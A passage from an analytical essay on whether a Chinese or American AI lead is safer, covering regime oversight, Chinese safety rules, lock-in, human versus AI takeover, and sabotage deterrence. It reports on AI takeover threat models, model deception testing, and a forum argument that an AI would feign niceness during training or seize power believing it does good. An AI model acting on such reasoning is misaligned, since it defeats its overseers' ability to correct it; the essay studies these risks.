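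Fear would help most if the party feared models with hidden, dangerous goals. But censors naturally look for models that criticise the government, and a model could repeat the party line perfectly while hiding such a goal. The party may also find AI too useful to hold back. One commenter on the essay suggests that AI could enforce party loyalty better than people can.

An authoritarian government can also stop a profitable project quickly. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted a record share sale by Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. No court or legislature could have delayed them. One participant in the discussion about x-risk doubts that the United States is the country to bet on if controlling AI eventually requires a government to shut down popular and lucrative systems. President Trump's dismissal of AI dangers in September 2026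 gives that doubt some support.

But a government can use this power only if it knows that something is wrong, and the same power lets it persist in a mistake. China kept its zero-COVID policy for nearly three years. The June 2026 essay says a worried Chinese engineer would have to speak "up" and not "out", because the state often punishes people who raise true problems in public. So the party's ability to stop a dangerous project depends on an internal channel like the one that failed in Wuhan.

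Commercial pressure may be weaker in China. According to the essay, private investment in AI there was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. Even with the highest estimate of Chinese government funding, $56 billion, the total was less than a quarter of American private investment. China also turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after the United States lifted a ban on them, and it publicised court rulings that protect workers whom companies want to replace with AI. The essay treats this as evidence that China is willing to slow AI down for other goals. But China may also have refused the chips because it wants to build its own chip industry and compete better later.

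State funding also creates pressures. Shih says Chinese banks will lend to a company in a strategic sector even if it never makes a profit, so such a company could afford a long pause. But the funding depends on Xi's priorities, and AI is one of them. Officials have also approved bogus semiconductor projects in return for a share of the funds, and dozens went to prison. A ministry that approved fake chip projects, whether through ignorance or corruption, might be similarly unreliable in judging a safety test.

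Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that once autonomous AI runs basic functions of the state, authoritarian governments are just as vulnerable to losing control of it as democratic ones, much as neither can keep polluted air from crossing its borders. This is plausible for systems that no institution could restrain. Before that point, however, a government still has to notice problems and act on them, and its institutions affect how well it does so.

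### What China has said and done

China's government has written about the danger of losing control of AI since at least 2024, when it published the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The 2025 edition warned that future systems may "pose risks of competing with humanity for control", which Singhal considers stronger than the comparable language in European and Californian law. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a third edition followed in September 2026 and extended the framework to AI agents and open-source models.

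*China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that Xi has stressed human control over AI and that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has called for stronger AI security. The government is also turning its principles into rules for AI agents that should leave decisions about an agent's actions to its user. Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks when Anthropic's researchers warned in September that AI might escape control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

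However, the framework is guidance, and the binding rules have mostly had other purposes. Since March 2022, large platforms have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Rules for generative AI require identity checks, content controls and human review of politically sensitive functions. The penalties Mills reports were for apps that broke labelling rules, including Jianying and Jimeng AI. These rules give the state experience in supervising developers, but they don't show that it could detect a deceptive model.

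Newer rules come closer to addressing the problem. The Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion on liability for harm caused by AI. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that for software, a victim must show that the provider was at fault, but official commentary says developers owe users more care as their systems become more autonomous. In November, China was also preparing safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting and gives no date for the standards. If the standards apply to models that companies use only internally, they would cover systems that could escape before they were sold.

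### How Chinese laboratories test their models

There is little public evidence about safety work inside Chinese companies. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and maintain safety teams. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai scored low in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 ratings, but so did two American companies, Meta and xAI. The gap between high- and low-scoring American companies was therefore at least as large as the gap between the low-scoring American companies and the Chinese ones.

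Some Chinese researchers do test for loss of control. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of Chinese and foreign models that covered strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between agents. It used a framework the laboratory had developed with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety. No model crossed the laboratory's red lines. The models are now more than a year out of date, but the laboratory was testing for the right risks.

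Participants in another online discussion, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, ask where China's equivalents of METR are and whether Chinese researchers have ever resigned in protest over safety. One points to a 2024 report by Concordia AI as evidence that Chinese experts do discuss AI safety, sometimes including the risk of extinction, though much less prominently than Americans do. Another replies that leading developers publish little wherever they are, but that reply is weaker now that METR's staff have begun working inside Anthropic.

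The June 2026 essay concedes that Chinese developers put less time and care into safety, but finds no compelling evidence that this has made their models less safe in practice. It cites a comparison of open models in which China's GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, 14.5 percent, while two open models from OpenAI had rates of about 47 and 59 percent. The comparison included no other American models, so it does not show how GLM-5 compares with the best closed American models.

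DeepSeek's models look worse than American ones at resisting misuse. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The centre is part of a government that wants American companies to win, and a model that complies with malicious requests won't necessarily escape its developer's control. But the results do suggest that DeepSeek had put less effort into safeguards than American companies had.

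Chinese developers are more open than American ones in releasing the weights of many of their best models, so foreign researchers can look for flaws without permission from the company or the party. This partly makes up for the lack of critics at home. Open release would not help with a model that a leading project kept for itself, and a state with a large lead would have good reasons to stop publishing.

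### Accidents under both kinds of government

Nuclear and biological accidents offer a rough test of whether authoritarian states handle dangerous technology worse.

| Accident | Country | Type of work | When the full cause became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym waste explosion, September 1957 | Soviet Union | Military | The government acknowledged the accident in 1989 |
| Windscale reactor fire, October 1957 | United Kingdom | Military | The government released the full inquiry report in 1988 |
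| Three Mile Island meltdown, March 1979 | United States | Civilian | A presidential commission reported in October 1979 |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, April 1979 | Soviet Union | Military | Russia's president admitted the cause in 1992 |
| Chernobyl explosion, April 1986 | Soviet Union | Civilian | International experts corrected the Soviet account in 1992 |

The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the American meltdown at Three Mile Island happened within a week of each other. The anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, who ran the regional party at the time, admitted 13 years later that the military was responsible. At Three Mile Island, reporters arrived within hours, and investigators published their findings in seven months.

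The two nuclear accidents of 1957 make democracy's advantage less clear. When a fire broke out at Windscale, which made plutonium for British bombs, the public learned about it within days. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report, partly to protect nuclear cooperation with the United States. It stayed secret for three decades, almost as long as the Soviet Union took to acknowledge the Kyshtym explosion.

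Democracy also did not ensure that warnings reached the people who needed them. In 1977, a valve stuck open at another American reactor, much as one later did at Three Mile Island, but Three Mile Island's operators never learned the lesson. Soviet engineers knew by 1983 that inserting the control rods in Chernobyl's type of reactor could briefly speed up the reaction, but Chernobyl's operators did not. The two countries differed more after the accidents. Soviet television announced the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout, and the first official account blamed mainly the operators.

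Five famous accidents can't settle the question, especially since the worst cover-ups may never have been discovered. They do suggest that military secrecy explains much of the delay in both kinds of state. But regime type also affects secrecy. The Soviet Union kept design flaws in a civilian power station secret, which would have been harder in a country with a free press. A democracy would lose much of its advantage if it ran its AI project as secretly as Britain ran Windscale.

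### What cross-national studies add

In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths. In a country of 100 million people, a rise in income per person from $2,000 to $14,000 would mean 764 fewer deaths a year. Democracies and countries with better institutions also lost fewer people. But deaths in an earthquake depend on building codes and rescue services, while the harm from a laboratory accident would depend on other things. Democracies also tend to be wealthier and more competently administered, so it is hard to isolate the effect of democracy.

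Luis Martínez studied honesty more directly in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). He compared the growth that 184 countries reported between 1992 and 2013 with satellite measurements of their lights at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 percent, so one whose economy grew by 3 percent would report about 4 percent. The exaggeration was concentrated in parts of GDP that rely on government figures and are hard for outsiders to check.

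If autocracies also hide disaster deaths, Kahn's comparison makes them look better than they are. The finding about outside checks matters more for AI, because officials in an authoritarian state may be fairly honest about numbers that others can verify and dishonest about the rest. Internal safety test results are among the hardest to verify. Foreign inspectors could reduce the problem without a change of regime, if the regime let them in.

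### A lead won from behind

Part of the difference between an American and a Chinese lead comes from how close the race would be, not from how either country is governed. China is behind and has far less computing power. If it took the lead in the next few years, the lead would probably be narrow, and American companies would be racing to win it back. A participant in the x-risk discussion attributes perhaps two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to a higher risk of AI takeover and three-fifths to a worse future without one, but adds that a Chinese win would tend to coincide with a close race, which itself raises the risk of takeover.

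In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can maintain a safety level equal to its capability gap divided by its rival's enmity, which is how much the rival dreads losing. With an enmity of 0.5, shrinking the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the safety level the leader can maintain from 0.8 to 0.2. The leader's form of government affects this calculation only if it changes the rival's enmity.

The two effects are easy to confuse when we compare countries. Suppose the risk of losing control is as follows:

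| Leader | Wide lead | Narrow lead |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 10% | 25% |
| Authoritarian state | 15% | 30% |

If half of American wins come with a wide lead, an American win carries an average risk of 17.5 percent. If only a tenth of Chinese wins come with a wide lead, a Chinese win carries an average risk of 28.5 percent. Of the 11 percentage points between them, 5 come from the regime and 6 from China's position in the race. A democracy that came from behind to win would face the same extra 6 points of risk.

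An authoritarian state could merge its domestic projects to reduce some of that danger, but it would still have foreign rivals close behind.

Governments rarely choose which country will lead. As a participant in the discussion of CCP and USG AGI points out, American policy is more likely to determine whether China gets AGI 3 to 6 months or 6 to 12 months after the United States. For that choice, what matters most about China's institutions is how safely its developers would work in second place.

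## If the leader keeps control, how much do its values matter?

A leader's values matter mainly if it keeps control of its AI and can use it to get what it wants. If it loses control, it has little influence on what happens next. Suppose that extinction scores 0, a decent leader with controlled AI would bring about a future worth 80 points, and a selfish one would bring about a future worth 30. If both have a 20 percent chance of keeping control, and losing it means extinction, the decent leader is better by 10 points on average. If both have a 90 percent chance, the difference is 45 points. So the more a long lead helps with alignment, the more the leader's values matter.

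Some rulers might score below zero. A future in which a sadist used AI to torture people on a vast scale could be worse than extinction, and the sadist's skill at alignment would then be a bad thing.

### How AI could make a regime or creed last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say a feature of society is locked in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and points out that a locked-in society can keep changing. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might look very different centuries later, but which country had won could still affect how well things went.

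MacAskill thinks regimes and creeds have changed mainly because nobody had the technology to preserve them. Advanced AI could remove several of the usual causes of change:

| What has ended regimes and creeds so far | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Much longer lives, or digital copies of the ruler |
| Later officials reinterpret the founders' rules | An AI that enforces the rules, with the original version kept for comparison |
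| Children reject their parents' values | Designers who choose the values of AI citizens, and perhaps of human children |
| People change their minds | Technology that lets people fix their own beliefs permanently |
| Foreign powers intervene | A single dominant power, or defences that no attacker can overcome |

A dominant government that wanted to preserve a constitution could train an AI to understand and enforce it, then put every police and military machine under that AI's control. The government would store copies of the AI in several places. Whenever a later version had to settle a dispute, officials could reload the original to check that the later version's goals had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

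A dictatorship built this way might need few secret police, because most of its citizens would probably be AI systems that the regime could design to approve of it.

The main reason to doubt lock-in is that no regime has ever lasted like this. Holden Karnofsky once argued that this could be the most important century, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of that argument. He called his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since made the case for lock-in in much more detail, but it still depends on technology that doesn't exist.

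A ruler would not need all of this technology at once. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. A government that could secure itself for ten years might use that time to develop the means to secure itself for fifty.

### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson compares a misaligned AI takeover of the world with a takeover by a person using obedient AI. He leans towards thinking the human takeover would be worse, though he presents this as a rough note.

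Davidson expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from both during their lives. Developers, by contrast, try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and they can watch a model far more closely than society can watch a person.

But an average person would not take over the world, and perhaps an average AI wouldn't either. We should therefore compare the humans and AI systems that would seize power, and this could reverse the ranking, because we know much less about what AI systems will value. Suppose we score values so that higher is better. Humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, and any human or AI system that scores below 40 seizes power if it can. If both distributions are normal,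 the humans who seize power average about 35 and the AI systems that do so average about 22, even though AI systems score higher overall.

Davidson then argues that a single threshold is misleading. Whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their goals are than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI with kind goals might take over because it thought doing so would let it do more good. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

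Selection also makes a bad human leader more likely. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and those who would seize the world for themselves are probably unusually ruthless and self-obsessed. They may also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. But some ruthless people behave badly only to get ahead, and they might treat others better once they had nothing left to gain.

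His largest concession is that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward finishing on time or using resources well, with much less training in kindness and honesty. An AI with those goals might fill the future with efficient activity that has little value to anyone.

Readers of the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* raised several objections. One accepted the argument only if alignment is easy, and expected training that rewards results to make it hard. Another argued that a capable AI would act nice during training whatever its real goals were, because acting nice would earn it rewards for as long as it needed them.

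Others argued that human rule would at least leave humans alive, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead and most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if all they want is to be feared. One commenter replied that past tyrants spared many people because they needed them, and that a ruler who could replace everyone with more agreeable AI companions might not bother to keep people alive.

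Several readers also thought the world could recover more easily from a human ruler, who might die or have a change of heart. This objection is weaker here than it would have been for past tyrants because, as another reader noted, the ruler would ask a superintelligence how to stay in power, and it might find a way to make the ruler immortal.

This doesn't settle the comparison, but it affects some earlier results. In one example, merging American AI projects cut the risk of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points and raised the risk of a power grab by 5. The merger is a bad idea if the two disasters are equally bad. If a power grab is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, the extra 5 points count as half a point, so the merger is worth it.

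Davidson's selection argument also applies more strongly to a chief executive than to a president. A chief executive would have to defy a government to rule the world. A president whose country wins the race could gain the same power without ever deciding to seize it, so we should expect the president to be closer to an ordinary politician. We would therefore learn much more from the president's decision about whether to give the power back than from the chief executive's.

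### Malevolent and fanatical leaders

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) discusses four personality traits that tend to occur together. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own benefit. Narcissists overestimate their importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths lack empathy and guilt, and sadists enjoy other people's pain. Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have had several of these traits to an extreme degree.

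Malevolent people may be overrepresented among leaders, since Machiavellian people and narcissists often want power badly and their traits may help them get it. Psychopathy is also associated with extreme risk-taking. Althaus and Baumann therefore expect malevolent leaders of an AI project to ignore more warnings and skip more precautions, so bad values could also make a leader worse at keeping control.

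Screening candidates would be difficult because standard tests rely on interviews and questionnaires, and a clever, self-controlled person can lie in both. Many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless servants of the people.

Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen the long-term risks "fairly weak". Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and ideology or instability may explain much of that harm. Althaus and Baumann still think character makes a real difference in autocracies. Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, for example, held great power but used it far less destructively than Stalin did.

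*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* looks at beliefs instead of personality. Fanatics are certain that they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. By the essay's count, fanatical actors caused 69 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800, while democracies caused less than 3 percent. It also counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities. The essay acknowledges that its classifications are debatable, and a count by regime can miss help from other countries. A commenter on the essay gives the example of Indonesia, where massacres in 1965 and 1966 killed between 500,000 and a million people, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers.

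A sincere fanatic may be more dangerous than a selfish tyrant. Most selfish people would need only a small part of the universe to satisfy all their wants, but a fanatic may want the whole universe to follow one creed. In a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one participant contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no reason to make anyone suffer forever and might compromise.

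The essay also reports a survey about eternal punishment in six countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent of respondents agreed that people should create hell if it didn't exist, and gave consistent answers to two related questions. The figure was 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Only 1,084 of 3,082 participants passed the quality checks, and agreeing with an abstract statement online is very different from inflicting such punishment. But a ruler with obedient superintelligence would not need many people's agreement to inflict it.

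More sophisticated alignment may not protect us from such a ruler. Developers might build AI that does what its user would want after learning more and thinking it over. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that this is unlikely to help, because many fanatics would reject the idea that learning more should change their beliefs, and the person they wish to become may be even more devout. Developers could instead train AI to follow written principles, but a fanatic in charge would choose the principles.

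Few candidates for AI leadership now fit this description. The essay counts only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they produce about 0.5 percent of the world's economic output. The essay describes China's government as authoritarian and hostile to democratic principles, but also as a pragmatic technocracy that long ago abandoned Mao's fanaticism.

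### What would an authoritarian-led future be like?

Some who prefer an American lead still think life under a dominant Chinese Communist Party might be fairly good for most people. The party represses its critics partly because it fears losing power. If superintelligent AI made rebellion impossible, the party could safely tolerate complaints and protests. Good AI planning might also prevent economic disasters like the Great Leap Forward. On this view, the main loss would be moral progress. Slavery ended and women gained the vote partly because people could publicly attack the accepted morality of their time. A comfortable society that stopped having such arguments might never discover what it was doing wrong, for example to animals or digital minds.

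Repression could instead continue or get worse. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control just because they felt secure, and North Korea's is still repressive after holding power since 1948. The freedom to complain is also worth less if complaints can't change anything. A regime that designed its citizens to be content would have even less need to listen, and their contentment might not be good evidence that the society was good.

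Others object to the assumption that an American-led future would be better. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* is not confident that US government control of the world would be good. The US has supported coups against elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. V-Dem's figures also suggest that checks on the president weakened sharply in 2025.

Taiwan shares much of its cultural heritage with mainland China but is a liberal democracy, so the case against a Chinese lead is better understood as a case against one-party rule. The case for an American lead likewise depends on the United States staying democratic. MacAskill's point about designed citizens applies to democracies too, because moral progress could stop if a democratic majority gave its own moral views to every new AI citizen.

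### Does it matter how many people the leader represents?

Forethought's research note on world government roughly compares leaders by how many people they represent. Moving from one ruler to a body that represents a hundred million people increases that number by eight orders of magnitude. Moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. The note treats these numbers as a guide to moral diversity and uses them as part of its case for a coalition of democracies.

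The result depends on counting in multiples. In absolute numbers, the first move adds 100 million people, and extending representation to the whole world adds another 7.9 billion, 79 times as many. If every person has an equal claim to a say, the second move looks much more important.

If the aim is to include many moral views, counting in multiples makes more sense, because each extra person is less likely to bring a new one. Suppose 1 percent of humanity holds a valuable moral view. A single ruler chosen at random has a 1 percent chance of holding it. Among 100 people chosen at random, the chance that at least one holds it is 63 percent, and among 1,000 it is more than 99.99 percent. By this measure, nearly all the gain comes from the first thousand people, but only if they are drawn from the whole world. A coalition of rich democracies could represent hundreds of millions of people and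 still miss a view common only in India or Nigeria.

The number of people in power also matters because people can agree to fund moral causes together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but less than they want things for themselves. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on such a cause at one cent and a dollar spent on themselves at a full dollar. Nobody would pay for the cause alone, but if 1,000 people agree to give a dollar each, everyone gets ten dollars' worth of moral satisfaction for one dollar. The agreement benefits its members once more than 100 people join. A sole ruler with the same tastes has nobody to make such an agreement with, though a ruler who owned everything might fund the cause anyway after running out of selfish uses for the money.

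Formal representation without influence achieves none of this. The Chinese Communist Party has more than 100 million members, about as many people as in the note's first step, but most have no real say in who leads it. Giving people real votes can also fail. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a majority might ban the things that would make the future best, and that groups willing to make threats could ruin the gains from compromise.

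Counting the people represented also leaves out most of those affected. Forethought argues that including every country would add little, because a world democracy would fail to represent future people, animals and digital minds just as a coalition of democracies would. That omission also weakens the case for the coalition, since 100 million voters who agreed to exploit digital minds would be no better for those minds than one ruler who did the same. The difference of eight orders of magnitude in people represented is good evidence against one-person rule, but it is little help in choosing between two broadly based leaders.

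### Would a decent leader stay decent?

A leader's values may depend on its position. Some critics of centralised AI compare a single dominant project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who take it for good reasons. They argue that most people behave fairly well partly because they live among others with similar power, who can criticise them, refuse to work with them or offer something in return. A leader without rivals would not face those pressures and might not stay decent. The critics add that domination is wrong even if the leader stays kind, because everyone else would live at its mercy, like slaves with a benevolent master.

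A secure leader would also have less to fear, which is why Davidson thought a ruthless person might improve after winning. Safety from rivals removes reasons to be cruel as well as reasons to be considerate. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the leader wanted power for, so its deepest aims should matter most once nobody can oppose it.

The best reply to the critics is that a leader can make a binding promise while it still has rivals. AI could enforce that promise, just as it could preserve a dictatorship. MacAskill suggests that two countries could align all their military and police AI with a treaty, so that neither government could order its machines to violate the treaty. Each country would have to verify the other's systems, which would require a much better understanding of how AI models work than anyone has today.

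Such promises would also have to avoid locking in their drafters' mistakes, which is one reason to prefer a temporary charter like the one Forethought proposes. A leader could go further and train its military AI to stop obeying it when the charter expired, unless the other members had renewed the leader's authority. As with a model's built-in refusals, this would work only if others could veto retraining, and they would have to get that veto while the leader still needed their consent.

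## When would rival states accept the leader, and when would they try to stop it?

If rivals don't believe a leader's binding promises, they may steal its models, sabotage its data centres or start a war before its lead becomes decisive. The leader would then have much less time for safety work than the single-leader argument assumes.

### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival well later, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong enough to ignore the rival. The rival may then prefer to fight now, even if neither side misjudges the other. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger is greatest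 when the shift in power is large and fast.

Suppose a leader and its rival are dividing a stake of 1, such as influence over the world after advanced AI arrives. If the rival tries to stop the leader now, it can secure 0.4 of the stake but loses 0.15 in the attempt, for a net gain of 0.25. If it waits and the leader can later do as it likes, the rival expects only 0.05, so it acts now. It would accept the lead if it could count on 0.30 from a leader that had made a binding commitment.

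The leader would prefer that deal too. If the leader also lost 0.15 from a conflict, it would end up with 0.45, compared with 0.70 under the deal. But the rival knows that once the leader dominated, it could break the deal and take 0.95.

Let q be the chance that the leader keeps its promise. The rival accepts the lead if

0.30q + 0.05(1 − q) ≥ 0.25,

which requires q to be at least 0.8. Few governments trust a rival that much. However, Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or may expect the advantage to be temporary. Suppose it sees only an even chance that the lead will leave it helpless, and expects to keep its 0.4 otherwise. It then needs just 20 percent confidence in the promise. If it puts the chance of becoming helpless at 40 percent, it accepts the lead without any promise at all.

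The payoff a rival expects from losing is close to what the race model calls enmity, but a rival also has to consider the leader's competence. If a trustworthy leader has a 20 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and that would leave the rival with nothing, the promised 0.30 is worth only 0.24. The rival then does slightly better by acting, if acting removes the danger. Shared danger can also make states more willing to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding risks such as misalignment and proliferation to models of the AGI race could create conditions for agreement.

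### Would a nuclear-armed rival be helpless?

Fearon himself doubts that AI would make a nuclear power helpless. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a leader could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying nearly all its rival's weapons at once or by building a near-perfect defence. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, in an operation it could never test. The defender could respond with decoys or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

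In the example, China would have no reason to act if its nuclear arsenal guaranteed it at least 0.25 after the shift in power. It would also lose far more by attacking another nuclear power than by running a covert operation. With a loss of 0.35, acting would be worth 0.05, no more than submitting to an unbound leader. States without nuclear weapons have more to fear, but most also have less power to stop a leader.

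Leaders may still believe that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that stability depends more on such beliefs than on what the technology can do. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what makes an attack more tempting. A later version, published by RAND as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* and quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

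Mueller therefore advises the leader not to exaggerate how much AGI will increase its military power. But companies have an incentive to exaggerate, because such claims attract investment. Anthropic predicted a lead that rivals could not close. It wrote this for investors, but foreign governments can read it too.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly degrading a training run and eventually attack data centres. Each state expects this, so none makes the attempt. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and compares it to mutual assured destruction with nuclear weapons. It argues that the AI superpowers are already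 in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy.

On this account, a state's AI project threatens its rivals if the state loses control of the AI, and also if it keeps control and becomes dominant. Under this arrangement, good values would not protect a leader from sabotage, and nobody could gain the long lead that the single-leader argument requires.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises the objections that he and two RAND colleagues have raised. He doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious threshold for deciding when to strike. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and an ambiguous report could start a war. A state might also speed up its AI development, hoping to reach superintelligence before its rival could attack.

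The missing threshold seems to be the most serious problem. METR had inside access and still disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's July models might have crossed its early-warning threshold. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less than METR.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that covert sabotage of a single training run needs far fewer targets than a bombing campaign. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that this option disappears if developers protect their projects well against cyberattack and other sabotage. Rivals could then only threaten missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The strong security a leader needs to prevent theft would therefore make MAIM more dangerous.

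Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have also defended MAIM by arguing that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks how states could deliberately build trust. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about trust, sabotage might not stay limited. MAIM is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a way to keep them from fighting.

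Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each protects its own and keeps up with the other. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making AI infrastructure resilient enough to survive an attack, which would reduce the temptation to launch one. Mazarr's case relies partly on the assumption that superintelligence will arrive through many uneven steps. That assumption becomes less reliable as AI research speeds up.

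### What the two governments said in 2026

American officials have expressed both suspicion of China and some willingness to coexist with it. The government's 2026 threat assessment describes a Chinese strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. The 2026 National Defense Strategy, which is not specifically about AI, says that "a decent peace" is possible on terms that favour Americans but that China could also accept. NIPP (2026), a think tank that wants a tougher policy towards China, replies that Washington can't decide for Beijing which terms are acceptable.

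Some US legislators want the government to prepare in case another country takes the lead. An amendment published in June by the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed a programme to study competition with China over AGI and develop countermeasures against adversaries' military AI.

Chinese leaders may be less worried about an American lead than American leaders are about a Chinese one. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to make use of AI rather than to reach AGI. Mazarr adds that Chinese experts, according to most reports, do not expect a sudden strategic defeat and consider the spread of applications as important as having the best model. If these accounts are right, Beijing would expect much more than 0.05 from waiting. But both are American readings of Chinese thinking, and Beijing's public statements have dealt more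 with human control and UN oversight than with how it would respond to an American monopoly.

The two countries' leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says prospects for AI diplomacy have improved since then. Yet its August report on superpowers and AGI also raised the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centres as an extreme response to a surprise Chinese breakthrough. The strikes could come even before China developed AGI. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) records widespread criticism of the proposal as reckless, though its headline omits the condition of a surprise breakthrough. The report's author, Jacob Stokes, does not speak for the US government, but a Chinese official who read the report could reasonably conclude that some influential Americans would not accept a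 Chinese lead.

Data centres have already become targets in war. Iran bombed Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The attacks show that commercial ownership doesn't protect a data centre, though they were not preventive, because Iran was already fighting the United States.

### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The closest precedent for a monopoly on decisive AI is the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb, rather than accepting the American lead or attacking to end it. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee to direct a crash programme. Soviet spies had obtained details of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* uses this history to argue that an American push for AI dominance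 would provoke rivals to speed up.

Some Americans wanted to use their country's atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity to make atomic weapons in any country that was not a firm ally. President Truman did not adopt such a policy.

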